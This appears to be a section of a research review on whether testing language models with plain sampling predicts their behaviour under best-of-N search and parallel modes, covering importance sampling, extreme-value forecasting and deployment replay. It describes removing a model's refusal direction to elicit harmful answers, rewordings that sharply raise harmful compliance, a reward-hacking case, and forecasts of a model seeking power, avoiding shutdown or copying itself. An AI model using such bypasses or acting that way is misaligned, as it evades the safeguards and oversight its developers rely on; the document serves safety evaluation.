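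*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses the shortest possible step, a single token, and scores each token by how much training on human preferences raised its probability. A token that went from one in a billion to one in ten million became a hundred times as likely, while a common word that went from 50% to 60% became only 1.2 times as likely. Always choosing the token with the largest relative increase therefore tends to produce degenerate text. The method avoids this by considering only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. With that restriction, it earned higher average rewards from a separate reward model than greedy decoding or best-of-2 did on all six preference datasets tested.

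Very small verifier errors can also add up without any single step going wrong. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model chooses a, b or c with equal probability at each step, and a response is acceptable if it contains no c. The search picks each step at random, in proportion to the model's probability times the verifier's estimate of the chance that the response will end up acceptable. The verifier always rules out c, but it slightly overrates any partial response that ends in a.

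A verifier can block one behaviour perfectly and still amplify another. If the search would pick option a 50% of the time with an accurate verifier, it picks a 52.4% of the time with one that overrates a by 10%. Hardly anyone would notice that difference, but a behaviour that needs a at each of 50 steps becomes about ten times as common.

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is to let the search erase the latest piece of text at any step. It is more likely to do so when the possible continuations score poorly compared with the text so far. This helps most when the verifier detects a mistake one step late, as it might when a sentence turns out to be harmful only once the next one begins. They prove that the results come as close as desired to those of a perfect verifier, however long the response is, if the verifier's errors stay within a fixed factor and the check on finished responses is exact.

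In practice the benefits were smaller. When a language model wrote test cases for Python code, backtracking brought their lengths closer to the correct distribution, but not their types. Backtracking also takes longer, and its guaranteed running time grows with at least the square of the number of steps.

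## Do evaluations under plain sampling predict behaviour under search?

Developers usually test a model's character by drawing one or a few responses per prompt and counting how many show a behaviour such as flattery. They might use the count to predict how often the behaviour occurs on those prompts. They might also want to know the chance that it occurs at least once in a large deployment, which depends on how rates vary across prompts and on how many messages users send. If the product uses search, they need the rate in the responses that users receive. That rate also depends on where the scorer ranks responses that show the behaviour, which a count of plain draws doesn't measure.

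### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 responses to the business plan and finds no flattery. If the true rate were 0.3%, this would happen only 5% of the time, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound. The result is compatible with best-of-100 returning flattery 26% of the time, if the true rate is 0.3% and the scorer always ranks flattery first, or practically never, if the scorer always ranks it last.

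At 95% confidence, the worst case after n draws without flattery is

highest returned rate = 1 − 0.05^(N/n)

With 1,000 clean draws, this upper bound on the returned rate is 3% for best-of-10, 26% for best-of-100 and 95% for best-of-1,000. To bring that bound below 0.1% for best-of-100 without knowing anything about the scorer, the developer would need about 300,000 clean draws for this one prompt. If the developer knew that flattery didn't affect the ranking, about 3,000 would be enough.

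Plain sampling can also rank two models in the opposite order from search. Suppose model A flatters in 0.1% of draws, in polished prose that the scorer always ranks first. Model B flatters in 1% of draws, in gushing prose that the same scorer always ranks last. In 1,000 draws from each, B gives about ten flattering responses and A about one, with a 37% chance of none. A developer would choose A based on these results. But under best-of-100, A's users would get flattery 9.5% of the time and B's users almost never.

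The scorer doesn't have to be that consistent. If A's flattering responses are spread evenly across the top 10% of the ranking and B's across the bottom 95%, best-of-100 returns a flattering response 1% of the time for A and 0.006% of the time for B.

An accurate deployment forecast wouldn't help the developer either. With plain sampling and a million messages a day, A would flatter about 1,000 times a day and B about 10,000 times, so both are certain to flatter. With best-of-100 and the consistent scorer, A would flatter about 95,000 times a day and B zero times.

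### Importance sampling

Estimating a behaviour's rate by counting cases takes many samples when the behaviour is rare. An evaluator can instead sample from a second model, called the proposal, that shows the behaviour often, and correct for the difference between the two models. Each response that shows the behaviour gets a weight equal to its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the proposal. Other responses count as zero, and the average over all samples is the estimated rate.

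Suppose the tested model responds harmfully once in 10,000 draws and the proposal does so in half its draws. The harmful responses from the proposal then have an average weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 draws from the proposal are harmful, and 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 draws from the tested model itself, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful response.

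The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful response that the tested model can. But if the weights vary widely, a few responses determine the result, and a single run can be far off. The ideal proposal would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the tested model. Every weight would then equal the behaviour rate, so one draw would give the exact rate. Nobody can sample from this proposal directly, so evaluators have to approximate it.

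Angell and colleagues made their proposals by altering the tested models' internal activity. They compared each model's average activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then removed part of that direction while the model wrote. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they could blend the two models' token probabilities or let the original take over after the first few tokens. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests. Stronger steering produces more harmful responses but makes the importance weights less even, so the proposal that produces the most harmful responses isn't necessarily the best.

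With 1,000 draws per request, the estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary draws. Angell and colleagues report an overall saving of 10 to 20 times and say that 500 draws can be enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. However, they left out requests for which the ordinary draws produced nothing harmful, so the comparison doesn't check the rarest cases. The ordinary counts are also imprecise. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 10,000 draws produce about ten harmful responses, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%.

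Angell and colleagues also applied the method to sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 20 harmless but leading prompts. In one, the user calls nine-to-five work schedules outdated and asks whether the model agrees. A separate model scored each response from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and for coherence, and a response counted as sycophantic if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. It helped more with sycophancy than with made-up facts, because sycophancy was much rarer on these prompts. They chose leading prompts because a typical harmless prompt has a negligible chance of producing sycophancy, so the results don't show how common sycophancy is in everyday use.

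Angell and colleagues also used the method to compare harmful requests with their 25 rewordings. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The table compares it with the most harmful rewording for each model:

| Model | Estimated rate, original wording | Estimated rate, most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
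| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

For Phi-4, asking how such beliefs could be "most potently spread" raised the estimated rate by a factor of about 200,000, while best-of-100 can raise a rate by a factor of at most 100. A test that uses only one wording per request may therefore have a larger error from wording than from search. However, 10,000 ordinary draws are too few to confirm the smallest estimates. The two effects can also combine. At a rate of 19%, practically every batch of 100 contains a harmful response, so whether the user sees one depends on the scorer.

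Importance sampling could also predict how often best-of-N returns a harmful response, if the evaluator recorded scores. Under the best-of-N formula, the evaluator would multiply each harmful response's importance weight by N × U^(N−1), where U is the response's score quantile among plain draws. Suppose 1 in 10,000 plain draws is harmful. If the harmful responses all score at the 99th percentile, best-of-100 returns one 0.37% of the time, and if they all score at the 90th, about three times in ten million. Angell and colleagues didn't use a scorer, and nobody appears to have tried this extension. The method also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to test most commercial models.

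### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Exact rates for the test prompts are not enough to predict behaviour on untested prompts. If the new prompts come from the same source, the exposure formula gives part of the answer, with prompts in place of draws. When 1% of prompts have a rate above some threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 63%. Angell and colleagues used this method on 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst rates among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. They appear to have split the rewordings at random, which would put versions of the same request in both groups and make prediction easier.

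That approach fails for thresholds that no test prompt exceeds. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues handle this case with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood. They measure the rate for each test prompt, keep the ten highest, and fit a straight line relating log(share of prompts with a higher rate) to −log(−log(rate)). They then extend the line to estimate the highest rate among many more prompts.

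In simpler terms, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest rate by the same proportion. In this invented example, the proportion is one third:

| Number of prompts | Highest rate to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast results for much larger sets. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the transformed rates instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was off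 by a factor of ten:

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate among the prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set rate | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one case (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The forecasts of the highest rate were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 1.7 figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The extreme-value method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method, and a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

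To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword in these tests instead of the rate of the behaviour, which misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 requests and counted those containing a keyword. The average error for the highest rate was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. They excluded substances for which any of the first 100 requests already worked at least half the time. The method correctly predicted whether a larger set would contain a request that worked that often in 75% of cases.

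They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere when system prompts gave it different jobs and personalities. On individual questions, their forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell-curve method. On questions where no test prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points. The questions were multiple-choice with two options, so the results may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in open conversation.

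All of these forecasts extrapolate to more prompts, while best-of-N samples more responses to each prompt. Their rates can still be used to estimate risk under search. If the riskiest of 100,000 prompts elicits the behaviour in 1.7% of responses, best-of-100 has an 81% chance of sampling it at least once.

### Other estimators

In 2026, Pernice and Aranguri proposed estimating the rate of a rare behaviour by making it common and then extrapolating to the original model. They mix the token scores of the original model and a version without its tendency to refuse, in varying proportions. As the original's share increases, the logarithm of the rate of compliance with a harmful request falls roughly in a straight line, at least once the rate is below 50%. If the mixture complies 10% of the time at a share of 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, extending the line to a share of 1 gives an estimated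 rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original model.

On Qwen 3 4B, the method was used to identify which harmful requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 draws, after it had refused each of them 100 times in a row. The method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling and also did better than importance sampling. This doesn't establish that its estimated rates are accurate, because a method can do well on this task by ranking the requests correctly even if its rates are all ten times too high.

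*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that requires only sending prompts and reading responses. It starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 10% with the most extreme responses. It then varies those prompts, accepting only variations whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats the process. Each round reaches a set of prompts ten times rarer. With Qwen3-14B, three rounds ended in a set where 41% of responses were almost entirely repetitive, so the estimated probability of such a response is 0.1³ × 0.41, or about 1 in 2,400. The estimate took 3,700 responses.

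RARETRAP has been tried only on repetitive and extremely long output. Its prompts are 40 tokens picked at random with the help of a small language model, and changing that model altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against treating its estimates as rates in deployment. But because RARETRAP treats the system as a black box, an evaluator could run it on a product that uses search-based decoding, as users get it, without knowing the scorer. Testing for flattery this way would require a judge with a finely graded scale, because the method has to rank responses by how close they are to the target behaviour.

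ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* considers behaviours so rare that no sampling method may ever find an example. ARC tested very small models, with one to four layers, on random inputs and tried to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling worked best. Fitting a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating to its tails was less accurate, but it doesn't require any examples of the behaviour. ARC hopes such methods could eventually detect a deceptive model that behaves well on every input anyone thinks to test. The experiments involved only one token at temperature zero, which is a much simpler problem than estimating how often a chatbot deceives, with or without search.

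### Replaying real conversations

All these estimates depend on the choice of prompts, and OpenAI has a way to make them realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have a new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the predictions were.

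The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts did so in 7. For only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than assuming that a new model misbehaves as often as the last one, and their average error by the measure chosen in advance was no lower. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 comparisons where rates had changed substantially.

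The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from real traffic had to come from the replay setup. They found that the setup caused most of the largest errors, and that with a perfect setup no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

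This result matters for search because a replay that draws one reply also differs in setup from a product that compares several. Under best-of-20, that difference alone could make a prediction 20 times too low. Developers could avoid the problem by running the product's full search during the replay, but this would take correspondingly more compute.

Williams and colleagues aimed to detect any new misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, roughly the upper bound on its rate if 100,000 replies contain none. A behaviour just below that limit could go undetected and still appear in almost 0.3% of replies under best-of-100, or nearly 3,000 cases per million messages.

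### How developers test parallel modes

Several companies sell a more expensive mode that makes multiple attempts at each message in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could materially change the risk. The tables on disallowed content, destructive actions, prompt injection and conversations about mental health list GPT-5.5 but not Pro.

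OpenAI did publish separate Pro scores for some tests of biological knowledge. On a set of biochemistry tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 31.0%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.3%, so switching to the parallel setting added about five times as much as moving to the newer model. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Pro scored 81.7%, just above the expert baseline of 80%, while the ordinary model scored below it. These scores measure capability, and a mode that makes a model more capable needn't make it more sycophantic. But they show that parallel attempts can change results enough that using the ordinary model as a proxy for Pro would miss a crossed threshold.

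It is reasonable to argue for relying on the ordinary model's results. If Pro simply picks one of several attempts, it can return only what the ordinary model might have written, and it can at most multiply the rate of a behaviour by the number of attempts. OpenAI estimates that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would be flagged for possible harassment, before other safeguards. If Pro chose among ten attempts, its rate would be at most 0.56%. That may be tolerable for many products, and a scorer that disfavours harassment would bring the rate close to zero, but a tenfold increase could matter a great deal for more dangerous behaviours.

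The limit doesn't apply if the system writes a new answer after comparing its attempts. TechTarget describes Google's Deep Think mode as exploring several ideas at once and revising and combining them before it answers. Combining attempts may produce an answer that no single attempt would have contained, so the system's behaviour has to be measured directly.

Google gave Deep Think its own model card, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, the card includes a separate review under the company's framework for severe risks. Google reported in its launch announcement that Deep Think did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on content safety and objectivity of tone, but refused harmless requests more often.

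Deep Think's extra refusals could come from the parallel attempts or from the reinforcement learning Google used to develop its longer reasoning. To separate the two effects, Google would have to run the same trained model with the parallel attempts switched off.

Published results also often can't be used to calculate behaviour under search. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives some safety results as changes from an earlier model, without the actual rates, so a reader can't work out even the worst case for N attempts.

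OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how one risk grows with the number of attempts. In its test of multi-turn jailbreaks, the model passes with n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The test measures exposure across repeated attempts, so it doesn't show what an ordinary user of a parallel mode would receive.

No published study seems to have run a broad evaluation of a model's character under both plain sampling and heavy search. The closest are the sycophancy experiments by Sharma and colleagues and by Papadatos and Freedman, which used the same prompts with one draw and with up to 32. But these covered only a few kinds of sycophancy, and the researchers didn't use plain samples to predict the results. Shapira and colleagues did predict the direction of change, but not its size.

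### A deciding experiment

For best-of-N, enough plain samples with their scores must predict the returned rate, because the formula is a theorem. It is an open question how many samples are enough in practice, and whether the ordinary rate alone is good enough for most behaviours. An experiment to find out could run as follows:

1. Choose 200 prompts, including false claims, bad business plans and harmful requests, and fix one judge for each behaviour.
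2. Draw 10,000 plain responses to each prompt at the product's usual settings. Label them with the judge.
3. Score all of them with several scorers: a reward model trained on human preferences, a safety classifier, the model's own likelihood, and a random number generator as a control.
4. Publish the predicted rate for every behaviour and scorer at N = 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000.
5. Run best-of-N on new draws, 100 times per prompt for each N and scorer. Have the judge label the winners without knowing which N or scorer produced them.

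The largest setting needs 100,000 new draws per prompt, and the smaller settings can reuse them. The total is 22 million responses, about 40% more than Angell and colleagues drew from their five models.

The predictions in step 4 come from sorting the n plain responses by score. The response in position r, counted from the bottom, wins a random batch of N with probability

C(r − 1, N − 1) ÷ C(n, N)

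where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four responses and batches of two, the chances from bottom to top are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Adding up the chances of the responses that show the behaviour gives the predicted rate.

A rival set of predictions should assume that search changes nothing, as developers do when they use results from plain sampling to assess a parallel mode. If these predictions were within a factor of two of the measured rates for nearly every behaviour and scorer, at the N a product uses, the practice would be justified. If only the predictions based on scores were that accurate, developers could keep testing with plain samples but would have to record how the scorer ranks them. The random scorer should leave every rate unchanged, and any other result would point to a fault in the experiment.

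The predictions will be least reliable at N = 1,000, where more than 99% of winners come from the top 50 of the 10,000 responses. The prediction for any one prompt therefore depends on a few dozen responses, although averaging over 200 prompts would help. For a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 100,000 responses, nine in ten prompts would have no example among their 10,000 responses, so those predictions would need importance sampling.

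A response that wins because it fools the scorer may also fool the judge, so people should read a sample of the winners, including some that the judge passed. The researchers should then repeat the experiment with a search that scores unfinished responses, a case the formula doesn't cover.

Outsiders can't do most of this with a commercial product, because they can't see its candidates or its scorer. They can still send the same conversations to the ordinary and the parallel mode and compare the replies. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats gave weaker but informative predictions of misbehaviour, so outsiders wouldn't need a company's private logs. With 10,000 conversations, a rise in flattery from 0.1% to 0.3% would mean about 30 cases instead of 10.
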